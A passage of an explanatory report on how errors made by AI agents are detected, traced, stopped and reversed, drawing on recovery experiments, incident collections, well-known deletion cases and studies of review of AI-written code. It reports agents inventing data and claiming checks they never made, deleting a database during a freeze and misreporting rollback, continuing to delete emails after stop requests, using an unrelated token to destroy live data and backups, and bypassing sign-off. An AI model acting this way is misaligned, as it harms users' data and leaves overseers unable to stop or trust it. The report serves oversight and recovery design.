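In one run, a user wanted a memo and a social media post about the most expensive recurring charges in a bank account. The bank's website listed seven automatic payments, but the agent opened none of them. It invented four subscriptions and their prices, saved them in the memo and published them in the post. The post appeared 50 steps after the agent had left the bank's website. Editing the post would not have corrected the memo or recovered the real charges.

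The researchers replayed each run up to the error, or to a point 5 to 25 steps beyond it, and then handed control to the model that had made the mistake. This produced 2,250 starting points, and the model made three separate attempts from each. In the first, the researchers told it only to continue and complete the task. In the second, they also told it that an earlier step contained an error. In the third, they told it the step, the application and the type of error. An attempt counted as a recovery only if the model completed the whole task correctly.

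| Model | Starting points | Told nothing | Told that an error exists | Told where it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| Three weaker models | 1,867 | 1.8% | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The differences between the columns give a rough measure of each kind of failure. The three stronger models recovered from 69 of their 383 starting points without help. Telling them that an error existed added 24 recoveries, which suggests failures to notice the error. Telling them its location added another 48, which suggests failures to locate it. In the remaining 242 cases, or 63%, they failed even when told the location.

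That last figure overstates how hard the repair itself is. The model had already failed these tasks three times, so it may have repaired the error and then failed at something else. The smaller figures are net differences between separate attempts, so they partly reflect chance. The annotators may also have marked the wrong step in some runs. The paper's agreement figures cover whether a run succeeded, not where it went wrong.

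The kind of error determined which information helped. When models took over immediately after an error, they recovered from 33 execution errors in each of the three conditions. When told that an error existed, they recovered from 15 more errors, 13 of them perception errors, probably because they reread what was on the screen. When told the location, they recovered from another 23, of which 19 were planning errors. No model recovered from a planning error unaided. Similarly, people catch slips more easily than mistakes in the plan.

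### Why agents repair the visible result

In 1,539 of the starting points, the error had spread beyond the application where it began. Recovery then required the agent to return to that application and repair the error there. The overall recovery rate is the share of attempts in which the agent returned, multiplied by the share of those that succeeded:

| What the agent knew | Returned to the source application | Recovered after returning | Recovered overall |
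|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about an error | 33.0% | 10.2% | 3.4% |
| That an error existed | 39.0% | 13.0% | 5.1% |
| Where the error was | 93.0% | 9.7% | 9.0% |

No agent recovered without going back to the mistake. Agents that didn't go back worked on later outputs, such as the post in the bank example. Knowing the mistake's location nearly tripled the share of agents that went back, but did not raise the success rate among those that did. The location may still have helped with repair, because agents that went back without being told it may have had easier cases.

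Losing evidence of the error may also hinder recovery. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. When they took over the task 20 steps after the error, they recovered unaided in 5 of 247 cases. At 25 steps, when the screenshot of the error was no longer visible, they recovered in none of 180. Recoveries were already so rare at 20 steps that these figures cannot show how much the missing screenshot mattered.

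Training helped with more recent errors. When the researchers trained one of the weaker models on 8,577 examples of successful recovery, its unaided recovery rate rose from 0.35% to 10.33%. When they trained it on error-free work instead, the rate stayed at 0.35%. Even the model trained on recoveries never recovered when it took over the work 20 or more steps after the error.

These results suggest that "something is wrong, fix it" is a weak instruction to give an agent. Among the stronger models, it produced only a third of the improvement that came from also giving the error's location. A supervisor can therefore help considerably by finding the source of the error, even if the agent makes the repair.

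### Who caught the errors in a working laboratory

The three X-ray experiments in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* show how people and agents divided this work in practice. One scientist directed a lead agent and four specialists, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurements and reported the results. The researchers kept every message the team sent during more than 50 hours of activity. AI models then searched the messages for corrections and linked each one to the original mistake, the message that first caught it and the message that reported a fix. Across the three experiments they found 392 corrections:

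| Participant | Errors introduced | Errors caught first | Fixes credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 | 1 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 | 74 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 159 | 70 |
| Not identified | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The scientist caught about 15% of the errors and was credited with one fix, to the program that connected the agents to the instrument. The fixes column adds up to only 145 partly because 146 corrections changed a mistaken belief, such as a wrong diagnosis, and required no repair to code or settings. In another 89 cases, the message that pointed out the error also reported the fix, and the audit did not credit anyone separately for the fix.

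The scientist caught several mistakes by looking at plots of the results. In one case, the team had set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm, and the lead agent had confirmed the setting. The scientist noticed that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. A specialist agent then found that the program was not applying the setting and corrected it. In another case, the scientist saw that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and the agents traced this to a bias in how they chose new positions. The scientist could spot both problems without knowing their causes by knowing what the results should look like.

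The count leaves out errors that nobody caught, so these figures are not catch rates. The diary studies of everyday errors had the same limitation. The links are also uncertain. A human annotator accepted 18 of 21 sampled correction chains, and two AI models from another company accepted 84% and 79% of all 392. The study covered one scientist at one instrument, so it cannot show how another team would divide the work.

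### When a diagram of the steps helps

Most users cannot call on specialist agents to explain a fault, so they depend on how the software presents the agent's steps. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagram that showed each step as a box and the flow of data as lines. Users could open a box to see the step's inputs and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed recorded runs in 46 sessions, half with the diagram and half with only the chat, its progress display and the final output. The agent had failed at the task in every run, and users had to judge whether it had succeeded.

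Users judged the run correctly in 7 of 23 sessions without the diagram (30%) and in 15 of 23 with it (65%). The benefit varied with the kind of error:

| Error | Correct without diagram | Correct with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The request sent two groups of articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The request omitted a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read old reviews but did not use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
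| The agent treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The first two errors changed the shape of the diagram. One participant noticed the missing sheet because the diagram had two branches where the task needed three. The unused reviews left a less obvious gap. The fictional place didn't change the diagram's shape, because the agent followed a sensible-looking screening process but was wrong about one address. To catch that error, users had to question the address itself. This explanation fits what participants said, but the numbers for each error are very small.

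Users who had the diagram were right more often when they compared different sources, such as the request and the output. They were right in 11 of the 13 sessions in which they did this, but in only 4 of the 8 in which they looked at both the diagram and the output without comparing them. Users chose how to review, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to compare sources.

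Every run in the study contained an error, so a user who distrusted every run would have scored 100%, and the results cannot show whether the diagram made users reject good work. Wu and colleagues also measured only whether users recognised a failed run, not whether they could name the faulty step.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) comes closer to testing whether people can locate an error. People answered ten multiple-choice questions about coding agents' runs, including where an error was and what caused it. They were right 95% of the time with a visual display and 76% with the ordinary logs. But the questions told them what to look for, which a real reviewer has to work out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no such gain in accuracy with the display they tested. This is perhaps because their tasks involved answering questions, so the errors may have been more in the content than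 in the order of the steps.

### What a record must contain

A finished document often contains too little evidence to show how it went wrong. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had an AI auditor look for flaws in the methods of research done by other AI systems, such as choosing which experiments to report based on their results on the test data. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it had only the final paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. A human auditor's accuracy might differ, but the paper would contain the same limited evidence.

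The cases above suggest what a person needs in order to trace an error:

| Contents of the record | What a person can find out |
|---|---|
| The original request and every instruction between agents | Whether an agent made the error or followed a faulty instruction |
| The source data as the agent saw it | Whether the agent misread or invented a value |
| The inputs and outputs of each step, with links between steps | Where a value first became wrong and what it affected |
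| Settings, with evidence of their effect | Whether the program applied a setting or ignored it |
| Each objection and repair, with its author | Whether anyone repaired the error or only acknowledged it |
| Every file, message and outside system that received the value | Which copies still need correction |

The software should record these things as the agent works, because the agent's own account may be false. In the bank example, the agent posted that it had checked a second website, which it had not yet opened. The X-ray paper cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which most papers by leading AI agents reported results that did not trace back to the logs. It also cites Kalinin and colleagues, who could not fully reconstruct afterwards why decisions were made in microscope experiments.

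Missing steps are harder to record. The log has no entries for the seven payments the agent never opened, so a reviewer has to compare the logged steps with what the task required. Listing the requirements beside the log would make such gaps easier to see.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) warns that automatic checks of where results came from can verify only that the files agree with one another, not that a result is right. The invented subscriptions in the memo matched those in the post, and the €270 in the spreadsheet matched the email. To find the error, somebody has to open the bank's list of payments or the hotel's price page. The record should include a copy of such pages, because a price may change before anyone looks. The record's list of affected files and messages then shows which actions somebody may need to reverse.

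## Stopping and undoing an agent's actions

If an agent has only written something, people who find the faulty step can correct the text. If the agent has also acted on the error, correcting the text isn't enough. For example, if the transport manager's agent had paid for a non-refundable hotel room in the wrong city, correcting the conversation wouldn't recover the money.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents carry out tasks, distinguishes an agent's context from its effects on the world. Software can always roll back the context by deleting everything after a chosen point, but whether it can roll back the effects depends on the actions. For example, a web search leaves nothing to undo, but a deleted file can be restored only if a copy exists. The paper gives each task a "reversibility ratio" between 0 and 1, which depends on the agent's tools, so developers can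 calculate it before the agent starts.

To recover from a harmful action, people need time to intervene, a stop that works and something left to restore from. Suppose an action takes effect *a* minutes after the agent starts it, and a person needs *n* minutes to notice and *s* minutes to stop the agent. The person can prevent the effect only if

n + s < a.

An answer in a chat usually has no effect until somebody uses it, so *a* is large. An agent can delete a database in seconds, and the database can then be restored only while a copy still exists.

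### Where recovery failed in 695 incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined publicly reported failures involving people and AI agents. The researchers searched 3,754 records in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, then checked 950 likely cases against the original news reports and kept 695. They drew up categories of failure from a random 200 and revised them more than sixteen times, ending with 12. Two of the researchers then independently coded 139 incidents. Their agreement on the categories ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

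They also recorded how much the agent did on its own. At low autonomy, a person takes part in each contribution the agent makes. At high autonomy, the agent leads, and the person only delegates, approves or observes. Four of the 12 categories concern recovery:

| Failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
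| People saw the failure but had no real chance to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| People could not undo the action, correct the outcome or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

An incident can appear in more than one row. Lack of time is the only one of these failures that occurred mostly at high autonomy, even though the collection contains 453 low-autonomy incidents and only 242 high-autonomy ones. One of the six low-autonomy cases was an Apple news summary that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final. Readers saw the error as soon as the system produced it. An agent works through several steps, so there might have been a chance to stop it partway, but in the high-autonomy incidents nobody could act in time.

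Publicised incidents don't show how common each failure is. Journalists favour severe cases, organisations seldom announce a failure they caught internally, and nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the contrast may partly reflect newer products. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the relative sizes of their counts. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 overall. None of the 23 needed a new category.

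### Four deletions and what came back

Early accounts of a deletion can be wrong about what is lost. Four well-known cases turned out as follows:

| What the agent removed | When people noticed | What stopped the agent | What they recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's live database (Replit, July 2025) | Afterwards | Nothing | The data, through a rollback |
| The contents of a drive (Antigravity, late 2025) | Afterwards | Nothing | Few or no deleted files, but most had copies elsewhere |
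| Hundreds of emails (OpenClaw, February 2026) | While it was happening | Ending the program on the computer | Unknown, though recovery was probably possible |
| A database and its backups (Cursor, April 2026) | Within ten minutes | Nothing | An old backup, then apparently all the data |

The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform that lets people build software by chatting with an agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze intended to prevent any changes, then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, but in posts reproduced by the news site LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, already listed database changes among the things a rollback discards. Lemkin told Fortune that,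 in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account. Trying the rollback would have been a better test, because an agent's reply to a challenge is also weak evidence.

The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes a Greek photographer who lost the contents of a drive while using Google's coding tool Antigravity to write a program for sorting his pictures. He had turned on "Turbo mode", which lets the agent run commands without asking. The agent ran a command to clear one project's temporary files, but the command targeted the whole drive and bypassed the Recycle Bin. Tom's Hardware reports that he tried recovery software, which could not retrieve his images. He had already backed up most of the files on another drive.

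Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete, but to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, her real inbox contained more text than the model could process at once, so OpenClaw replaced the earlier conversation with a summary that left out her instruction to wait. A screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows her asking the agent to stop, with increasing urgency, between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept deleting emails. She had to run to her computer to end the program.

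Yue could probably have restored the more than 200 emails that Wang and colleagues describe as irreversibly deleted. The commands in the screenshot put emails in the trash, where they stay for 30 days according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. Neither Willison nor The Daily Star reports whether she restored them.

The fourth case involved PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds. Thirty hours later, Railway still could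 not tell Crane whether it could recover the data, so he restored a backup that was three months old.

Crane announced three days after the deletion that Railway had recovered the data, which many reports of the case leave out. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used.

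Lemkin and Crane both had reason to think their data was gone when it was not. After a deletion, it therefore makes sense to read the documentation and contact the provider before rebuilding anything, and to stop using the affected drive, since new files can overwrite deleted ones that software might otherwise recover.

### A stop that does not depend on the agent

Yue's requests reached OpenClaw as messages in the conversation, so stopping depended on the agent acting on them. Ending the program worked because it did not depend on the agent. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in other incidents, where people usually regained control through something other than the interface they used to give instructions, such as a second device or an administrator.

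A reliable stop has to act on the software around the model. It can end the program, cancel its access token or cut its connection to the system it is changing. A person on a phone needs a way to do at least one of these remotely. Cancelling the token is especially useful when the agent runs on somebody else's computer, but it does not recall a request that another system has already accepted.

The same goes for limits set in advance. Crane writes that Cursor's rules and his own project's rules both prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions. Lemkin had declared a freeze. These limits were text that the model was supposed to follow, and Yue's case shows that such text can also drop out of the model's context. If the email service had required her confirmation before deleting anything, losing the instruction would not have mattered.

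Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. If the manager's agent has cancelled a hotel booking but not yet made the new one, an emergency stop leaves the traveller without a room. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that common agent software treats a step as settled once a tool returns its result. A fault can then leave a task partly done, with some effects already final. Whoever stops an agent needs to find out which steps it had finished, then either complete the task or reverse those steps.

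### Keeping something to restore from

The simplest protection is delayed deletion, in which the system hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. Abdelwahab writes that the interface now has the same 48-hour delay, and that Railway also delays deleting the backups.

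The delay before a deletion becomes permanent has to be longer than people take to notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at 5 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office. The rental firms discovered the PocketOS problem quickly because they had customers at the counter on Saturday morning. An archive that staff open once a month would need a much longer delay.

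Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. Suppose a database and its backup each have a 1% chance of being lost in a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. If a single command can erase both and that command is the main danger, the chance is close to 1%, and the backup adds almost no protection. Crane makes the same point about PocketOS, whose backups Railway stored in the same volume as the original data.

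Restricting what a token can do reduces the risk of a harmful action. Crane had created his token only to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete volumes. He writes that all of Railway's tokens had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that some were limited to one workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make it obvious which one to pick. Even a project token might not have prevented this deletion if it covered both the test and live environments, so an agent working on tests needs a token that doesn't work on the live system.

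Snapshots protect against smaller errors, such as a bad edit. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that saves each file's old content before changing it, so one command can undo the change. These saved copies cover only changes made through the agent's own file tools, so OpenDev also takes a snapshot at every step that modifies files and keeps the snapshots separate from the user's version history.

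Other systems let the agent work on a copy first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents a file system that holds back an agent's changes and records a snapshot after each command. Going back to an earlier snapshot does not erase the later ones, so a user can reverse a mistaken rollback. This matters because a rollback discards good work along with bad. When Railway recovered PocketOS's original database, for example, the company presumably had to combine it with bookings entered since the old backup was restored.

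*Aegis OS* (2026) deals with changes that other people or agents make while an agent is working. Before it copies the agent's work into the real project, it compares the original files, the current files and the agent's versions. If two agents have changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it rejects the whole batch. It can also run a test before copying. Suppose one agent renames a function while another adds code that uses the old name. The comparison finds no conflict because the edits are on different lines, but the test fails and nothing is copied.

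A rollback should normally restore the agent's context and its files together. If only the files go back, the agent continues as if its edits were still there. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both and keeps a memory of the abandoned attempt so that the agent can use what it learned. But restoring the context is risky when the agent has acted outside the restored system, because the agent loses its record of those actions. For example, an agent that returns to a point before it paid a bill may pay again. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and restricts what the agent can retry after a rollback.

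Users also have to know what a rollback includes. Replit says its rollback now leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and never restores the live database automatically. Restoring the live database requires a separate tool, which goes back seven days on the Core plan, according to Replit's *Data recovery*. Someone who clicks "rollback" and sees the old version of an app could easily assume that its data has been restored too.

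### Compensating for what nobody can reverse

When an action has changed someone else's system, the agent may have no earlier state to restore. It can instead take a compensating action, which offsets the effect of the first one. Database researchers introduced this approach, called a "saga", in 1987 for long tasks. Each step has a matching compensation, and if the task fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order.

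Suppose the manager's agent buys a train ticket, books a hotel and asks the finance department for money, then learns that the conference is cancelled. The agent would withdraw the request, cancel the hotel and return the ticket. This does not recreate the original situation, because the railway may keep a fee and the finance department has read two emails.

*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply such methods to AI agents. SagaLLM generates compensations when it plans a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails. A language model writes the logic for these compensations, so they can contain errors. STRATUS uses a separate "undo agent", which keeps a list of completed actions and reverses them depending on a measure of the problem's severity. Harm that this measure does not capture would presumably not trigger a reversal.

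Some effects of an agent's actions cannot be adequately compensated for. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a gym's booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, it reported that it could not restore the person's place. In another incident, an agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a deceptive request. Deleting the exported file would not remove any copies already made. The Daily Star cites a Bloomberg report that OpenClaw sent more than 500 unwanted messages after an engineer connected it to his iMessage account. An apology can correct what the recipients believe, but it requires sending them another message.

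### Approval before irreversible steps

Systems can avoid some of these problems by holding back external effects until the rest of the task has passed its checks. For instance, an agent can prepare an email without being able to send it. *Cordon* (2026) groups an agent's actions into a transaction, records local changes reversibly, and holds outgoing effects. It checks the whole group against the agent's permissions and other rules before releasing anything. After releasing an external effect, Cordon no longer treats it as recoverable by rollback.

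An agent can leave the final decision to a person, but asking about every step wastes that person's attention. Asking is worthwhile only if it saves more time on average than it takes. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, and an approval takes two minutes and catches 80% of the wrong ones. If a user can reverse a file edit in five minutes, asking for approval saves an average of 0.04 minutes, far less than the two minutes it takes. If an irreversible deletion would cause 40 hours of work, asking saves an average of 19.2 minutes. Approval requests are therefore most useful when the system reserves them for actions that are hard to undo. Aegis OS is designed on the same principle, with snapshots and private copies meant to spare users the fatigue of constant requests.

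Approval can still fail. Wang and colleagues found incidents in which an agent skipped the approval request, and others in which the one operation that mattered had no approval step. People may also come to approve everything out of habit. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access and bypassed the usual requirement for two people to sign off. It deleted and recreated an environment, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

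Crane recommends a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The request should also describe the action in terms the person can check. Crane could have learned very little from "Delete volume 3d2c?", but "Delete the live PocketOS database and all its backups?" would probably have been enough to reveal the mistake. The system must look up these facts itself, because a description written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake. In its written explanation to Crane, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

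Reserving approval for irreversible actions also requires knowing which actions are irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* proposes that every tool have a label stating how reversible its actions are, and treats disclosing information as a separate concern. Reading a confidential file changes nothing, but sending its contents to someone cannot be undone. The paper notes that MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, already allows tools to be labeled read-only or destructive. But MCP's specification warns developers not to trust these labels unless they trust the source. The right label can also depend on how a company has set up its system. At Railway, the same deletion could be undone if it was made on the website, but not if it was made through the programming interface.

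POLAR tries to work out whether an action is reversible instead of relying on declarations. According to *Can You Undo It?*, POLAR uses a structured description of actions and their effects to look for a sequence that would reverse the proposed action, and rejects actions that score too low. This could block necessary actions as well as harmful ones. For example, a company legally required to delete a customer's data wants the deletion to be irreversible.

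### Testing whether undo works

Researchers have built many more of these mechanisms than they have tested. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and other information over time, found that 27 offered any kind of rollback and that researchers almost never measured how well recovery worked. The survey recommends measures that database engineers already use, including how often recovery succeeds, how much recent data it loses and how long it takes. By these measures, PocketOS first recovered with three months of data missing, then apparently recovered the rest about three days after the deletion.

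Mohammadi and colleagues tested their system, Atomix, by introducing faults into typical agent tasks. Atomix holds back irreversible effects until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive, and compensates for reversible ones if the task fails. It helped the agents recover without leaving partial effects behind, and added only microseconds of delay. It also prevented irreversible actions from taking effect too early, except that it could still miss those wrongly labelled as reversible.

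A low score on such a test can mean that an agent recovers badly or that it could not do the task even without a fault. *UndoBench* (2026) separates the two by running each task twice from the same starting conditions, once normally and once with a fault. Its main measure is the percentage of the tasks an agent completes normally that it also completes with the fault. Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and another completes 50. With the fault, each completes 40 of the tasks it completed normally and no others. Both then succeed on 40% of all tasks, but on the main measure the first scores 50% and the second 80%.

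UndoBench also varies when the fault occurs. If a connection breaks before a bank receives a payment order, the agent can safely try again. If it breaks after the bank has paid but before the confirmation arrives, the agent may pay twice by trying again. The agent sees the same missing reply in both cases, so it has to check the account first.

The car rental firms had to serve customers on Saturday without their booking records, and Crane spent that day helping them reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The PocketOS recovery would still pass a test that only compares the restored data with the original.

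## Review and repair of AI-written software

Software has the longest public record of what happens to errors introduced by AI. Programmers keep their code in a version history, which records the date, author and altered lines of every change, or commit. On the code-sharing site GitHub, contributors usually propose changes in a pull request, which preserves the comments reviewers made before someone merged the changes into the project. Researchers can therefore trace a faulty line from the day it was added to the day it was removed. The history also keeps the earlier text, so a faulty line is easier to undo than the deletion of a database.

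AI tools often mark the commits they contribute to, either by using their own account or by adding a note that names them as co-author. Code that people paste in from a chat has no such mark. Programmers rarely record that a fix corrects an AI's mistake. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, searched the messages of public GitHub commits from January 2022 to October 2025 for statements that did so, such as "fix syntax errors caused by me trusting Copilot". They found 914 candidates, some of them false matches. Their search required strict wording, but the count is still very small compared with the hundreds of thousands of commits marked as AI work. For most errors, researchers have to infer the repair from later changes to the code.

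### Review before merging

Most pull requests from coding agents show no sign that a person reviewed them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 of these requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a measure of popularity. They found that 61.4% had no recorded review and another 22.7% had recorded reviews only from AI agents, so 84% had no recorded human participation.

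The figure depends on the projects at least as much as on the agents. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' requests and 30.8% of the people's. The kind of participation differed more. Among requests that received any review, people were the only reviewers of 25.2% of those written by people and 8.1% of those written by agents. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI, compared with under 2% on people's requests. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

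They also counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, although someone may have read and approved it without commenting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer and reached the target in the tenth month. By April 2026, developers were opening 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

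| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Throughout the period, about half of all pull requests received a human approval without a comment. Counting only comments would therefore have put human review at 21% by the end, when the true figure was 68%. However, an approval takes one click and does not show that anybody read the code.

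The percentages understate the growth in pull requests with no human review, because the total number of pull requests also rose. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those two dates, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

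The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. That fits the general limit on how much reviewers can read. Reviewers do not seem to have neglected AI code in particular, though. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

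Code review in open-source AI projects has also become less attentive. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed merged pull requests from 224 organisations. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had for all code in early 2024. The figure was 46% for code without detected AI use, though this group probably includes some unlabelled AI-written code.

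Reviewers may be writing more comments in total even if they write half as many per line, because the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024. The share of pull requests reviewed held up better than the number of comments per line, since people still formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detected AI use. But for accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, the share with a human review fell below 30%.

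### How long the issues survive

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to AI-written code after it enters a project. They collected 302,579 commits signed by five AI coding tools in 6,299 GitHub projects. They ran static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, on the code before and after each commit. They attributed an issue to the AI only if it was absent before the commit, present afterwards, and on a line that the commit had changed. They found 484,366 such issues, all in 9.1% of the commits.

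They then ran the same analysis on the latest version of each project and looked for the same type of issue in similar surrounding code. The survival rate is the number of issues still present divided by the number tracked:

105,364 / 464,900 = 22.7%.

| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
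| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |

The oldest group does not have the lowest rate, as it should if maintainers were steadily clearing a backlog of similar issues. This may mean that most issues disappear within weeks and the rest stay for a long time. However, the four groups contain different issues from different projects, so the table does not follow one set of issues as it ages. More than half of the tracked issues were also less than three months old, so the 22.7% figure mainly describes recent code.

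Most of the issues are minor. Liu and colleagues classed 89.3% as "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but may never cause a failure. Unused variables are a common example. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, such as referring to a variable that does not exist, and 4.7% were security issues, some of which would become dangerous only if other code changed. The overall survival rate of nearly a quarter combines all three types, so the rate for serious bugs alone may be different.

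How quickly people repair an issue seems to depend on what draws attention to it. In Stirling-PDF, Claude left an unused variable, which a maintainer removed the next day as a style error. In ArchiveBox, Claude wrote code that silently ignored every error when loading a file, and a fix followed within hours, in response to comments from an AI reviewer. In Firecrawl, Devin used an undefined variable that would crash the program whenever that code ran, but the fix took 42 days. In December 2024, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit, and it was still in the latest version when Liu and colleagues checked. They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases cannot show how common such delays are.

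An issue can disappear without anyone deliberately repairing it. Liu and colleagues counted an issue as resolved if somebody had deleted or completely rewritten the file, even if nobody had noticed the problem. Deletion is common. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that 15% to 29% of first changes to added lines came from deleting the whole file, depending on who had written the lines. The 77.3% of issues that disappeared in Liu and colleagues' data is therefore an upper limit on the share that was deliberately repaired, apart from tracking errors.

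Tracking errors may be substantial. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that 85.9% were real and that the software had judged survival correctly for 84.8%. From the accuracy figures they report, one can work out that the software missed 9 of 48 surviving issues and wrongly reported 6 of the other 51 as surviving. If it makes mistakes at the same rates across the whole dataset, the true survival rate s satisfies

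0.227 = s × 39/48 + (1 − s) × 6/51,

which gives about 16%. This correction is very rough because it rests on 15 mistakes. The sample was also unusual, since nearly half of its issues had survived.

The study has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether AI-introduced issues last longer than those introduced by people. Liu and colleagues decided against one because unlabelled commits may contain AI-written code, and labelled commits may contain human edits. Earlier research they cite found that code smells in human-written software also persist. The AI commits removed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, but they introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they removed.

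### Whether AI code is corrected sooner than human code

Several other studies compare AI code with human code, and their findings conflict. According to Rahman and colleagues' review, Popescu and colleagues found that human-written lines last longer than lines from every agent they tested. Xia and Miller found that human and agent code last about equally long, but that agent code receives more fixes for defects. Kraishan found that people changed some agents' code less often than human code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that the odds of needing a follow-up fix within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans'.

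Rahman and colleagues tested how much of this disagreement comes from the methods. They took the 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 projects and analysed them in many ways. They separated Devin, which developers give whole tasks, from tools that developers supervise to varying degrees (mostly GitHub Copilot).

Their main measure is the hazard ratio. Among lines that nobody has yet changed, it compares how likely an agent's line and a human's line are to change at any given moment. If 2 in 1,000 untouched human lines change on a certain day, a ratio of 1.5 means that 3 in 1,000 agent lines do. A ratio below 1 means that the agent's code lasts longer. For Devin, the ratio depended heavily on the method:

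| Method | Hazard ratio for Devin | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
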